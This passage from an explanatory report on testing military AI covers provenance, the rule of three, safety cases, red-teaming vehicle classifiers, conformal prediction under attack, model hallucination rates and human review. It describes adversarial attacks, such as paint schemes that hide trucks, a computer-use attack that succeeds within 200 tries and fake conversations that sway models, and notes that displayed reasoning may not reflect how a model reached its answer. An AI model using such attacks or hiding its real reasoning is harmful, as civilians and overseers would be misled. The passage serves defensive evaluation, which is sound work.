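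The press coverage of the ship has the same weakness. Many outlets carried the story, but most were retelling CNN, so ten articles are hardly better evidence than one. CNN's four sources are stronger evidence, but they may all have heard about the episode in the same briefing. Analysts can look for signs of copying, such as identical wording or a shared mistake, and can ask each source how they learned what they reported. Language models make copying harder to detect because they can easily reword a story so that the copies share no phrases.

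### Marking what AI wrote

A reader who knows that a chatbot supplied a claim can check that claim first. A label on the whole document helps much less. The analyst in the ship case used AI both to interpret the cargo and to write up the result. The label "prepared with AI assistance" would fit both uses, although only the first created the false claim. More than a million people use the Pentagon's chatbot portal, so such labels could soon appear on so many documents that readers stop noticing them.

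A more useful mark would appear beside the sentence about the cargo and identify the model, the question the analyst asked and the documents the model used. It would also separate what the manifest lists from what the model inferred. This takes more work than a general label, though software could record most of it automatically. The mark may lead some readers to reject sound analysis because a machine produced it, so it should direct them to the evidence without implying that the claim is false.

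Unmarked text can also be mistaken later for independent confirmation. If the ship report had gone into an archive without a correction, another analyst's chatbot might have retrieved it months later and cited it as intelligence about the same ship. The analyst would then have seen two sources, though both came from the same mistaken answer. A withdrawn report therefore needs a correction everywhere it went, including the collections that AI tools search.

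### Looking for evidence against the claim

Dates, originals and labels help with evidence already collected, but the way a person asks for evidence can distort what is collected. Andrew Moore, U.S. Central Command's first AI adviser (U.S. Central Command, 2023), gives the example of a soldier who suspects a house in a civilian area because a black pickup is parked nearby. The soldier asks an AI system to find proof, and within seconds it returns 15,000 supporting items, even though the house is the wrong one.

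The example comes from the Iranian outlet Young Journalists Club, which credits the news agency Fars. Iran is at war with the United States and Iranian media have reason to stress the dangers of American AI, so the exact wording deserves caution, though the reasoning doesn't depend on who repeats it. The software has done what the soldier asked and left out whatever didn't fit, so it doesn't have to invent anything. Many of the 15,000 items may also come from one original source.

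A search like this can return many items for almost any house. If a city's files hold ten million records, and 0.15% of them could pass as signs of military activity near any house with a pickup outside, the soldier will get 15,000 items for any such house he picks. He can test for this by running the same request on several houses he has no reason to suspect. If they also return about 15,000 items, the search gives him no reason to suspect the first house more than the others.

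Asking the software to prove that the house is an ordinary home has the same flaw in reverse. The soldier learns more by looking for something common at ordinary homes but rare at command posts. Suppose a day of drone footage would show children coming and going at 70% of ordinary homes and 10% of command posts. Three independent reports put the probability of a command post at 77%. Footage of children lowers it to about 32%, and footage without them raises it to about 91%. If the drone filmed only at night, when no children would be outside at either kind of building, their absence leaves the probability at 77%. A report of "no evidence of civilian use" should therefore include where and when someone looked.

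At Minab, such a search could have found the playground, the sports markings and the separate entrance, which were visible from above and would all be unusual at a naval facility. Bloomberg reports that Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for anything that might disqualify it. That is a sensible response to the strike, but if the software searches only the databases already connected to Maven, it could still miss a remark like the one the analyst made in 2019.

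## What tests can show before use

Tracing a label back to its evidence can expose an outdated file, but it can't show how often the vision model mistakes farm lorries for army trucks. Testers have to measure that error rate before anyone relies on the software, and the number of cases they run limits what they can claim about it.

### The rule of three

Suppose a classifier labels 300 vehicles and gets every one right. Its true failure rate could still be one in 1,000, since software that fails that often would pass the same test about three times in four. To find the highest rate that reasonably fits a clean result, let p be the failure rate and n the number of independent trials. The chance of no failures is (1 − p)^n. Testers look for the value of p that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

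(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a system has no failures in a set of trials, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about three divided by the number of trials. After 300 trials without a failure, that bound is 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such trials. If a strike system may flag only one harmless vehicle in a million, showing that it meets this requirement takes about three million harmless vehicles without a false flag.

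A single failure weakens the claim. One error in 300 trials supports only "below 1.6%", and getting back to 1% takes about 470 trials.

Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence from a clean test. If a developer submits 20 versions that each fail 1% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through 300 trials without a failure. That version is no better than the others, so testers need to check the result on new cases. In its guidance, the White House budget office tells agencies to test AI products before awarding a contract, using data the vendor can't see, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*.

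### Failure rates too low to test

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) shows that demonstrating the reliability of software on which lives depend would take an impractical amount of testing. For example, aviation's limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that software meets this limit takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand.

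The paper also rejects two shortcuts. The first uses reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the decline in failures as engineers fix bugs, but these still need far too much testing. The second runs several separately written programs and multiplies their failure rates, which assumes that the programs fail independently. No experiment can confirm that assumption at such low rates. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 cases and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 100 million cases. If 1% of one program's failures also affect the other, they fail together about once in a million cases, 100 times as often.

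Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They argued that the required reliability is often near or beyond what engineers can achieve, and even more often beyond what they can demonstrate. The industrial standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software but states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out.

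Engineers therefore combine testing with other kinds of evidence, such as restrictions on use and redundancy. No system is dependable under all conditions, so a claim of dependability has to state the conditions it covers, according to the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007). For a vehicle classifier, the claim might cover daylight, dry weather and flights below 3,000 metres, with a rule that operators switch off the labels in other conditions. Redundancy might mean that a heat sensor has to agree with the camera.

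A structured safety argument, often called a safety case, ties the evidence together. The developer states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each, so that a reviewer can attack any step. But reviewers are rarely certain that such an argument is sound, and Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, treat that doubt as part of the calculation. Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases. If the expert is wrong, the system might, at worst, fail every time. The average failure rate could then be as high as:

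0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 1%

The remaining 1% of doubt outweighs everything else, so the argument alone supports a failure rate no lower than one in 100. But a system that fails every time can't pass 300 trials. If the system under test passes them all, Bayes' theorem lowers the worst-case average failure rate to about one in 9,000. A modest test and a good argument can together support a claim that neither could support alone, provided that the trials resemble real use.

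### When the test doesn't match the field

In security work, test conditions often don't match the conditions of use. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, criticise the nine-step scale on which the Pentagon grades new technology. An AI model can reach level seven, a prototype working in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. Their examples are target recognition that works in clear weather but not in fog, and a vision system trained on desert scenes that struggles in jungle.

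The rule of three can underestimate the failure rate when test conditions differ from those in use. Suppose a classifier passes all 30,000 clear-weather trials, which by that rule supports a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. If a tenth of its real cases come in fog and it fails on 30% of those, its overall failure rate is at least 3%, or 300 times that limit.

Trials also have to be independent, and repeated video frames of one truck are not independent, nor are repeated photographs of one face. If the 30,000 trials are frames of only 100 trucks, the limit is closer to 3% than to 0.01%.

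Testers can account for fog by filming in fog and weighting the results by how often it occurs. They can't do this for an opponent's behaviour, because it has no fixed frequency. An army that sees the classifier catching its green trucks will repaint them, and the share of repainted trucks can go from none to all in a week. The 95% confidence then no longer applies, because the testers sampled vehicles that the opponent has stopped driving.

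*Trust but Verify* (Perry, 2026) ranks language models for military decision support by weighting their scores on an existing suite of trustworthiness tests. This is a sensible way to discard the worst candidates, but a model's score on a public benchmark with fixed questions doesn't show how it copes with someone who writes new ones to defeat it.

### Red teams that adapt

A red team attacks a system on its owner's behalf, looking for the worst failure that a particular attacker could cause. Ordinary testers instead estimate how often the system fails in typical cases.

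The testing team should start with a copy of the model and a full description of its defences, because secrecy won't reliably stop a real opponent. The team designs an attack, the developers fix the weakness it reveals, and the team designs a new attack against the fix. The second attack matters most because it exposes defences that look strong only against old attacks, as Nasr and colleagues found.

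A red team's result applies only to the kind of attacker it imitated and the resources it had, so the report should state both. For example, testers might write: "With a copy of the model, six weeks and 50 paint schemes, the team found a scheme that hid army trucks in 64 of 80 drone passes." That is a failure rate of 80%, give or take nine points. The 80 passes must be different from the ones used to choose the scheme, because the best of 50 schemes was probably a little lucky on those.

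Reporting the success rate at a single attack budget can still mislead, since an attack that usually fails on the first try may well succeed within 200 tries, as happened when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer. Reporting it at several budgets lets a commander see whether the rate levels off or keeps climbing. The report should also date the budget, because as AI attackers improve, work that took a human team six weeks may soon take an opponent much less time.

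Few armed groups have a copy of the model and weeks to spend on it, so some people may object that such tests are too harsh. A team can answer this objection by reporting separate results for an attacker who has only paint, one who can also submit images and see the labels, and one who has the model. The team can't apply the rule of three to its own failed attacks, because it didn't draw them at random from an opponent's ideas. Fifty failures therefore don't show that fewer than 6% of the opponent's schemes would work.

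Red teams also need the legal right to examine the model. Browne and Bailey recommend settling data rights in the purchase contract so that the military can inspect and update the model.

### Certified robustness

A red team can show that an attack exists but can't show that none does. For small changes to an image, the guarantee that comes with randomised smoothing fills part of that gap. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise that the method adds to its copies of the image, and p the share of those copies that get the most common label. No change to the image smaller than R can then alter the result, where:

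R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The size of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its brightness values.

The guarantee covers only tiny changes. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and all 10,000 noisy copies get the label "truck". By the rule of three, p is at least 0.9997, so R is about 1.7. Turning one black pixel white in a colour photograph changes three values by 1 each, a change of size √3, or 1.73, which is just outside the guarantee. Darkening or brightening 10,000 pixels by 0.02 each, which was enough to fool the simple classifier described earlier, has size 2 and is also outside it. Neither change would necessarily flip the label, but the guarantee doesn't rule it out. More noise makes R larger, but it also makes the truck harder to see, so the classifier makes more mistakes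 on ordinary pictures.

A certified label can also be wrong. Covering a truck with a tarpaulin changes the image, and the software may label the new image "haystack" with a guarantee that small changes to it won't alter the label. Testers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the software labels correctly and for which R exceeds a stated size. This figure is useful when an opponent might alter image files on their way to the analyst.

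### A test plan for a vehicle classifier

Suppose an army wants software that picks out enemy trucks in drone video so that an analyst can look more closely. It will tolerate flagging up to 1% of civilian vehicles and missing up to 5% of trucks. These limits are only examples, and a system closer to a strike would need much stricter ones. The army could then plan its tests like this:

| Test | What the testers do | Result that blocks use |
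|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | Film 1,000 civilian vehicles and 300 army trucks in expected conditions | More than 4 civilian vehicles flagged, or more than 8 trucks missed |
| Degraded sensors | Repeat in fog, in darkness and over a weak video link | The same limits, applied to each condition separately |
| New locations | Repeat in regions that supplied no training footage | The same limits, applied to each region |
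| Subgroups | Film enough ambulances, buses and farm pickups to measure each | Any civilian group flagged more than 1% of the time |
| Active deception | Give a red team the model, six weeks and materials the enemy could buy | A cheap way to get a civilian vehicle flagged |

The limits in the table look stricter than the army's tolerances because they allow for chance. Four false flags in 1,000 are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 0.9%, while five would raise that upper bound above 1%. Software that meets the tolerances can therefore fail the test. A classifier with a true miss rate of 3%, well within the 5% tolerance, would miss more than eight of 300 trucks, and so fail, over half the time. The army can reduce that risk by filming more trucks.

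When a test is meant to predict how the classifier will perform in new locations, the number of regions tested matters more than the number of vehicles. If the classifier passes in 20 regions, it could still fail in as many as 14% of similar regions, however many trucks the testers filmed in each.

If the software fails the ordinary test, the army should not use it at all. If it fails only in fog, the army can still use it in other conditions, as long as operators can recognise fog and switch the labels off. If it fails in one region, the army should not use it there and should be suspicious of its performance in any other region it hasn't tested. A condition that nobody tested should count as a failure, or programmes will have a reason to skip the difficult tests.

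The classifier can fail the deception test in two ways. If the red team can easily hide trucks from it, the army can still use it to find trucks that analysts would have overlooked, but nobody should treat a lack of flags as evidence that a road is clear. If the team can make it flag a bus as an army truck by adding a few stickers, an opponent could trick the army into attacking civilians. In that case, the army should not use the classifier to propose targets until it requires a different kind of sensor to confirm each flag.

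These tests probably won't find a hidden trigger, even with more filming, so the army still has to control who can add to the training data. Before testing starts, someone who isn't responsible for the delivery date should set out in writing which results would block the software's use. Once the software is finished and a unit is waiting for it, people will be tempted to accept nine missed trucks even if the limit is eight.

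### Who tests military AI

Face recognition has public testers, including NIST and Britain's National Physical Laboratory, but military classifiers mostly don't. In the United States, the armed services test their own equipment, and the main test agencies are the Air Force Test Center, the Army Test and Evaluation Command and the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees them, sets policy and independently judges whether new weapons work. Congress put the office in charge of live-fire testing in 1986, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armoured vehicle.

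In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. The staffing table in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, adds up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives a higher figure of 126 posts before the cut. Either way, the office lost about two-thirds of its posts or more within weeks and has regained only some of them.

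The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. The cuts don't explain the whole drop, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended. Coverage is thinnest on the Pentagon's fast track for fielding new equipment, where the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 efforts as of February 2026. The reorganisation also closed the directorate that handled emerging technologies, and staff reported gaps in their expertise on electronic warfare, which includes jamming and false signals. But the office set up a new cyber unit and staffed it faster than most of the others.

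Staff told the auditors that the cuts raise the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented flaws. The auditors reported no confirmed case of this, but that is weak reassurance because an office with fewer testers will also find fewer flaws.

Hegseth's memo projected savings of $300 million a year, and he has defended the wider overhaul of weapons buying by saying that the Pentagon means "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". That argument makes sense when troops would otherwise go without something they urgently need. It is weaker for software that recommends targets, because skipping the test leaves the unit that uses the classifier to discover its errors.

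Oversight of AI is also understaffed. The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, whose job includes building trust in AI through rigorous testing, had filled three of its ten posts by February, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan were unfinished in April.

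Auditors surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's responsible-AI principles, which come from a memo and aren't binding. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Those six may well be the better-tested projects, because a team that has found no risks in a battlefield AI system has probably not looked hard enough, though some of the ten were still at an early stage.

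Outsiders can check less of this testing than they used to. By August 2026, the test office had put its annual reports, including old ones that had been public for years, behind a login that requires a Defense Department card. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) quotes a department official as saying that adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of US weaknesses from the reports. Critics see the move as an attempt to escape scrutiny, and the watchdog group POGO (2026) has archived the withdrawn reports. The official's worry is a reasonable argument for withholding a red-team report that describes which paint scheme hides a truck, but it doesn't justify withholding whether a system was tested against deception and whether it passed.

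## Stated confidence and abstention

Testing before use gives one error rate for many vehicles, but the analyst's screen usually shows a confidence score beside each label, such as "army truck, 97%". The analyst can use these scores to decide which labels need a closer look, but only if someone has compared such scores with what the vehicles turned out to be.

### Measuring calibration

Confidence calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. When software is well calibrated, about 97 of every 100 labels marked 97% are right. To measure this, testers run the software on vehicles they have already identified, sort the labels into bands by stated confidence, and count how many in each band were right. The results for 2,000 labels might look like this:

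| Average stated confidence | Labels | Share that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 400 | 52% |
| 75% | 400 | 66% |
| 90% | 600 | 78% |
| 99% | 600 | 91% |

This software is overconfident in every band. The usual summary figure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of labels in each band. Here it is 8.4 percentage points. This average does not reveal the most dangerous gap, which is in the top band. An analyst who believed that band's stated confidence would expect six mistakes among its 600 labels, but there are 54.

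Developers can correct the display by showing 91% wherever the software would have shown 99%. The correction works only while conditions stay the same, and a change in the base rate is enough to make it inaccurate. Even if it is right on average, it can be wrong in every region, for instance if the software is overconfident about southern vehicles and underconfident about northern ones.

Good calibration isn't enough to make a system useful. If one filmed vehicle in five is an army truck, software that gives every vehicle a 20% chance of being one is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the analyst choose which vehicles to look at.

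### Act, reject or pass to a person

The action threshold worked out earlier turns a calibrated probability into one of two decisions. If a person can also review the case at some cost, the system has a third option, which is to abstain from deciding.

Take software that can block connections to a ministry's network. A wrongly blocked connection costs 100 minutes of lost work, a missed intrusion costs 900 minutes of repairs, and an analyst can settle any case correctly in 10 minutes. If p is the probability that a connection is an attack, the average costs in minutes are:

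block: (1 − p) × 100
allow: p × 900
review: 10

Blocking is cheapest when p is above 90%, allowing is cheapest when p is below about 1%, and everything in between should go to the analyst. In general, the software should block without review when p > 1 − C_review / C_fa and allow without review when p < C_review / C_miss. If no analyst is available, it would block everything above 10%.

If the analyst is wrong one time in ten, the range worth reviewing shrinks to between about 2% and 44%, because above 44% the intrusions the analyst wrongly lets through do more harm than the needless blocks would.

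The rule also depends on well-calibrated scores. If the network software were as overconfident as the vehicle classifier in the table, only 78% of the connections it scored at 90% would be attacks. Blocking one would lose 22 minutes on average, more than twice the time a review takes.

For a strike, the upper limit is so close to 1 that the software should almost never act alone. If a wrong strike is 10,000 times as bad as the delay for a review, the limit is 99.99%. By the rule of three, showing that scores that high are accurate takes about 30,000 labeled cases without an error. In practice, the software can only dismiss a case or pass it to a person.

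### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to decide when to abstain without trusting the model's probabilities. It returns a set of possible labels, larger when the model is less certain, and guarantees how often the set contains the true label.

The method starts with n cases whose true labels are known and which the model hasn't trained on. Each case gets a score equal to one minus the probability that the model gave its true label, so a high score means the model did badly. The user picks a tolerable miss rate, a, and the method takes the k-th smallest score as its cut-off, where:

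k = (n + 1) × (1 − a), rounded up

With 999 cases and a miss rate of 1%, k is 990. For each new case, the method returns the set of labels that score at or below the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.93 and the model gives a vehicle a 70% chance of being an army truck, 25% a farm lorry, 4% a bus and 1% a fuel tanker, the scores are 0.30, 0.75, 0.96 and 0.99, so the set contains "army truck" and "farm lorry".

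If the new case comes from the same source as the 999 known ones, the returned set contains the true label at least 99% of the time, a share known as coverage. This is because the score of the true label is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and in 990 of those places it is no higher than the cut-off. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model produces larger sets.

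The number of known cases limits how low a miss rate the method can guarantee. Since k can't exceed n, a 1% miss rate requires at least 99 cases, and a rate of one in 10,000 requires at least 9,999. With fewer cases, the method can meet the guarantee only by returning every label.

The simplest abstention rule sends a case to a person unless the set contains exactly one label. The 99% guarantee covers all cases together, so more than 1% of the single-label answers can be wrong. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 vehicles have sets without the true label. If 9,000 of the sets contain several labels, including the right one, and the other 1,000 contain one label each, all 100 mistakes are among those 1,000, and the software is wrong in 10% of the cases it handles alone.

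Average coverage can also hide failures on rare threats. If one vehicle in 200 is an army truck, sets that never include "army truck" could still contain the true label 99.5% of the time. Li (2026), in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, found this problem in software that classifies network traffic. Overall coverage was close to its 95% target, but it was as low as 48% for one rare type of attack and 60% for another. Setting a separate cut-off for each type raised those figures to 98% and 94%, though the sets for the first type also grew. This approach requires known examples of each type, which an agency may not have for the attacks it worries about most.

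### When the inputs change

The proof assumes that new cases resemble the old ones. An opponent who alters an input can push the score of its true label to the top of the ranking. The model may then return one wrong label with no sign of uncertainty, so the abstention rule does not send the case to a person.

Li tested the coverage guarantee on language models fine-tuned to classify records of network connections. The study altered features that an attacker controls, such as the number and size of packets sent. These alterations were random, so they were weaker than a real attacker's best effort. With a 95% target, coverage fell to 84–85% on one public traffic dataset, 36–39% on a second and 8–9% on a third.

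Repeating the calibration on traffic altered in the same way brought coverage back to about 95%. But on the second collection, the sets then contained an average of 4.2 to 4.5 of the five possible labels, so at least four in five cases would go to an analyst. The sets were this large because the alterations had destroyed information that no cut-off can restore. The model ranked the true label first in only about a third of the altered cases, and on the third collection in about 15%, which is worse than guessing.

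The repair also requires knowing what the attacker will do. When an attacker could see the model's scores and keep the best of 20 alterations, coverage on the second collection fell again, to about 87% for one model and 76–79% for another. A standard statistical correction, which gives more weight to the known cases that look most like the new traffic, made no difference on the second collection. On the third, its results were erratic, with coverage of 16%, 73% and 64% in three runs.

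Li's best defence was to ignore everything the attacker could change. A model that used all the features was right more than 99% of the time on the third collection, but its coverage under attack fell to almost zero. A model restricted to features the attacker couldn't change, such as the number of packets sent in reply, gave the same answers in all 180 attack runs, but was right only 86–92% of the time on clean traffic. Deleting the obvious fields wasn't enough, because others, such as rates and averages, are calculated from them.

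The test altered records of traffic rather than the traffic itself, and some of the altered records may not correspond to anything an attacker could send. The restricted model's success also depends on a correct list of what the attacker can alter. Such a list is harder to write for a truck, because its owner can repaint, cover or reshape nearly everything a camera sees, though he cannot easily hide the heat of a running engine.

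### Guarantees that hold up to a limit

Other researchers have extended the conformal guarantee to any change in the input up to a fixed size, mostly with randomised smoothing. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) presents a method that runs the model on one noisy copy of each image, compared with about 100 for comparable methods, and returns prediction sets of similar size.

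Their method sets a stricter target on clean images so that enough coverage is left after an attack. For changes of size r and noise with standard deviation σ, keeping 95% coverage under attack requires a clean target of:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.95) + r / σ)

Φ converts a number of standard deviations back into a share. With σ at 0.5, the clean target is 99.6% for changes of size 0.5 and 99.99998% for changes of size 1.73, the equivalent of turning one black pixel white. At that higher target, the method would need at least six million known cases, and its sets would probably contain nearly every label. The noise must also be fresh and unpredictable for each image, since an opponent who knew it in advance could break the guarantee.

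Such guarantees usually make the sets larger. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) notes that an early smoothing method often produced sets too large to be useful. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that training the model on attacked images made the sets both smaller and more robust. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) offers another method, which leaves the sets small and calculates how far coverage could fall under an attack of a given size. This suits an agency that can't take on many more reviews but wants to know the risk it is taking.

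### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A system can also check whether an input resembles anything it has seen before. *Conformal Robust Set Estimation* (2026) describes two conformal approaches. One returns an empty set when no label fits well, which Li's rule treats as a reason to call an analyst. The other gives each new input a p-value, the share of cases at least as unusual as this one, counting the input itself:

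p-value = (1 + number of known cases at least as unusual) / (n + 1)

If only four of 999 known images are at least as unusual as a new one, the new image's p-value is 0.5%. A system that abstains when the p-value is 1% or below will wrongly flag no more than about 1% of ordinary images, by the same ranking argument as before. For a drone unit that films 10,000 vehicles a day, that is up to about 100 needless reviews a day.

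The check works well against fog, a new region or a damaged camera. It is weaker against an opponent, who can build a decoy that looks ordinary or alter an image too slightly to make it more unusual. An agency can also watch for a sudden rise in abstentions. However, Li warns that a high rate can come from a cut-off loosened to allow for attacks, so staff should first measure how often the system abstains on clean traffic.

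### How often language models guess

Unlike a vehicle classifier, which chooses from a fixed list of labels, a chatbot asked about a ship's cargo can write anything, and it may sound equally certain whether or not it has good grounds for its answer. The simplest sign of its confidence is whether it answers at all. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how well a model's choice to answer or abstain matches its ability to answer correctly.

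Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for its test of factual knowledge, defines the "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only in part. A rate of 59% therefore means that when the model didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 59% of the time, not that 59% of all its answers were wrong.

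That was the figure for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The October scores also make it possible to work out roughly what happens when three of these models face 100 questions:

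| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Wrong share of full answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 21% |

Opus 5.5 gives the most right answers of the three, but a full answer from it is about five times as likely to be wrong as one from Argon. The best model depends on the ratio of the harm a wrong answer does to the good a right answer does. By these figures, Opus 5.5 beats Carbon only if that ratio is below about 0.6. Argon is the best choice if the ratio is above about four, which is likely when the answer could send a boarding party to a ship.

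On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the guessing rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy. But an update can also raise the rate. On the current version of the test, GPT-6 Astra scored 50% and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 59%. An agency should therefore measure guessing again each time its supplier changes the model.

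These figures measure recall of facts, on questions hard enough that even the leading model gets about a third of them wrong or leaves them unanswered. Reading a manifest is a different task with its own error rate. An agency can measure that rate by asking the model several hundred questions from closed cases, requesting a percentage confidence with each answer, and building the same table as for the vehicle classifier. This is easier with questions that have only a few possible answers, such as "Does the manifest list any item under export control?", because staff can score them. A page of prose is harder to score because it mixes many claims, each with its own chance of being wrong.

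Staff should not rely on a model's displayed reasoning to check its answer, because the steps shown may not be the ones that produced the answer.

### When several models agree

An analyst who doubts one model might ask two more. If each is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, about one in 730 of their unanimous answers will be wrong. But models learn from much of the same public text, and attacks built for one often work on others. If a shared flaw makes all three wrong on the same 5% of questions, and each is still right 90% of the time overall with its other errors independent, about one in 17 of their unanimous answers will be wrong. Agreement among models is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources.

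Models that read each other's answers are even less independent. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, tested four small open models on multiple-choice questions, using conformal sets of answers meant to include the right one 90% of the time. When each model was shown an invented conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer, the sets included the right answer only 74% of the time on the same questions. Combining the four models' probabilities didn't help, because all four had read the same false conversation and shifted in the same direction.

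An attacker could do more damage by choosing the questions. Among questions where the combined system was unsure but its sets still usually contained the right answer, coverage fell from 87% to 47%. Sending every case with more than one possible label to a person didn't always catch the attack. When the false conversation changed the combined system's answer from right to wrong, the system returned only the attacker's answer 12% of the time, so no person would have seen the case. A larger model tested alone did this 71% of the time.

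The models were small and the conversations were fabricated, so the percentages may not carry over to the leading models of late 2026. The mechanism is still a reason to have each model answer before it sees what the others wrote, and to give the models different source material where possible. Disagreement is more useful than agreement because it shows that at least one model is wrong, and staff can send every such case to a person.

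## When human reviewers catch errors

Sending a doubtful case to a person helps only if that person notices when the recommendation is wrong. The errors that remain after review, called residual error, therefore depend on both the reviewer and the software.

### What gets past a reviewer

Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, and m the share of those wrong ones that reviewers accept. Then:

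residual error = e × m

Suppose software recommends action against 1,000 vehicles a day. If 2% of the recommendations are wrong and reviewers miss 10% of the wrong ones, there are 20 errors and two get past the reviewers. Then an opponent starts putting out decoys, and 10% of the recommendations are wrong. Because the decoys fool people as well as software, reviewers now miss half of the 100 errors, so 50 get past them. Both rates have risen fivefold, so the number of missed errors has risen 25-fold.

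An equally skilled second reviewer who works independently would cut the 50 errors to 25. But if 40 of them are decoys that nobody could spot in the footage, reviewing the same footage again can remove ten at most.

Reviewers also reject good advice. If they reject 5% of the right recommendations, the two days look like this:

| | Ordinary day | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 100 |
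| Wrong ones that reviewers accept | 2 | 50 |
| Right recommendations | 980 | 900 |
| Right ones that reviewers reject | 49 | 45 |

On the ordinary day, reviewers stop 18 wrong actions and block 49 right ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on the same costs that set the action threshold. If r is the share of right recommendations that reviewers reject, review does more good than harm when:

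e × (1 − m) × C_fa > (1 − e) × r × C_miss

On these numbers, a wrong action has to be more than 2.7 times as bad as a missed threat. A strike on a civilian vehicle usually meets that threshold, but a needless bag search doesn't. Some organisations tell people not to intervene at all. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of US Navy F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the stick during catapult launches because manual corrections make a crash more likely.

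If both mistakes are equally bad, reviewers meet the condition when they correct the software more often than they wrongly overrule it. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) builds a theory of human-AI teams on the same comparison. A team outperforms both its members only if they correct each other's errors. Knowing each member's overall accuracy doesn't help much, because the reviewer has to judge whose answer to accept in each case.

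Better software may not reduce the errors that get past reviewers, because reviewers may catch a smaller share of them. If software is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers miss 10% of its errors, 1% of its recommendations are errors that get through. If an upgrade cuts the software's error rate to 2%, but reviewers who now rarely see a mistake miss half of them, the figure is still 1%. There is evidence for this effect. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments in which people followed more bad advice from consistently accurate software than from software whose accuracy varied. Campagner and colleagues found in seven clinical case studies that clinicians could end up correcting the AI less when it was much stronger than they were, which the paper calls a "dominance trap".

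The formula also leaves out every truck that the software failed to flag.

### Experiments with civilians and soldiers

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly on civilian tasks. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

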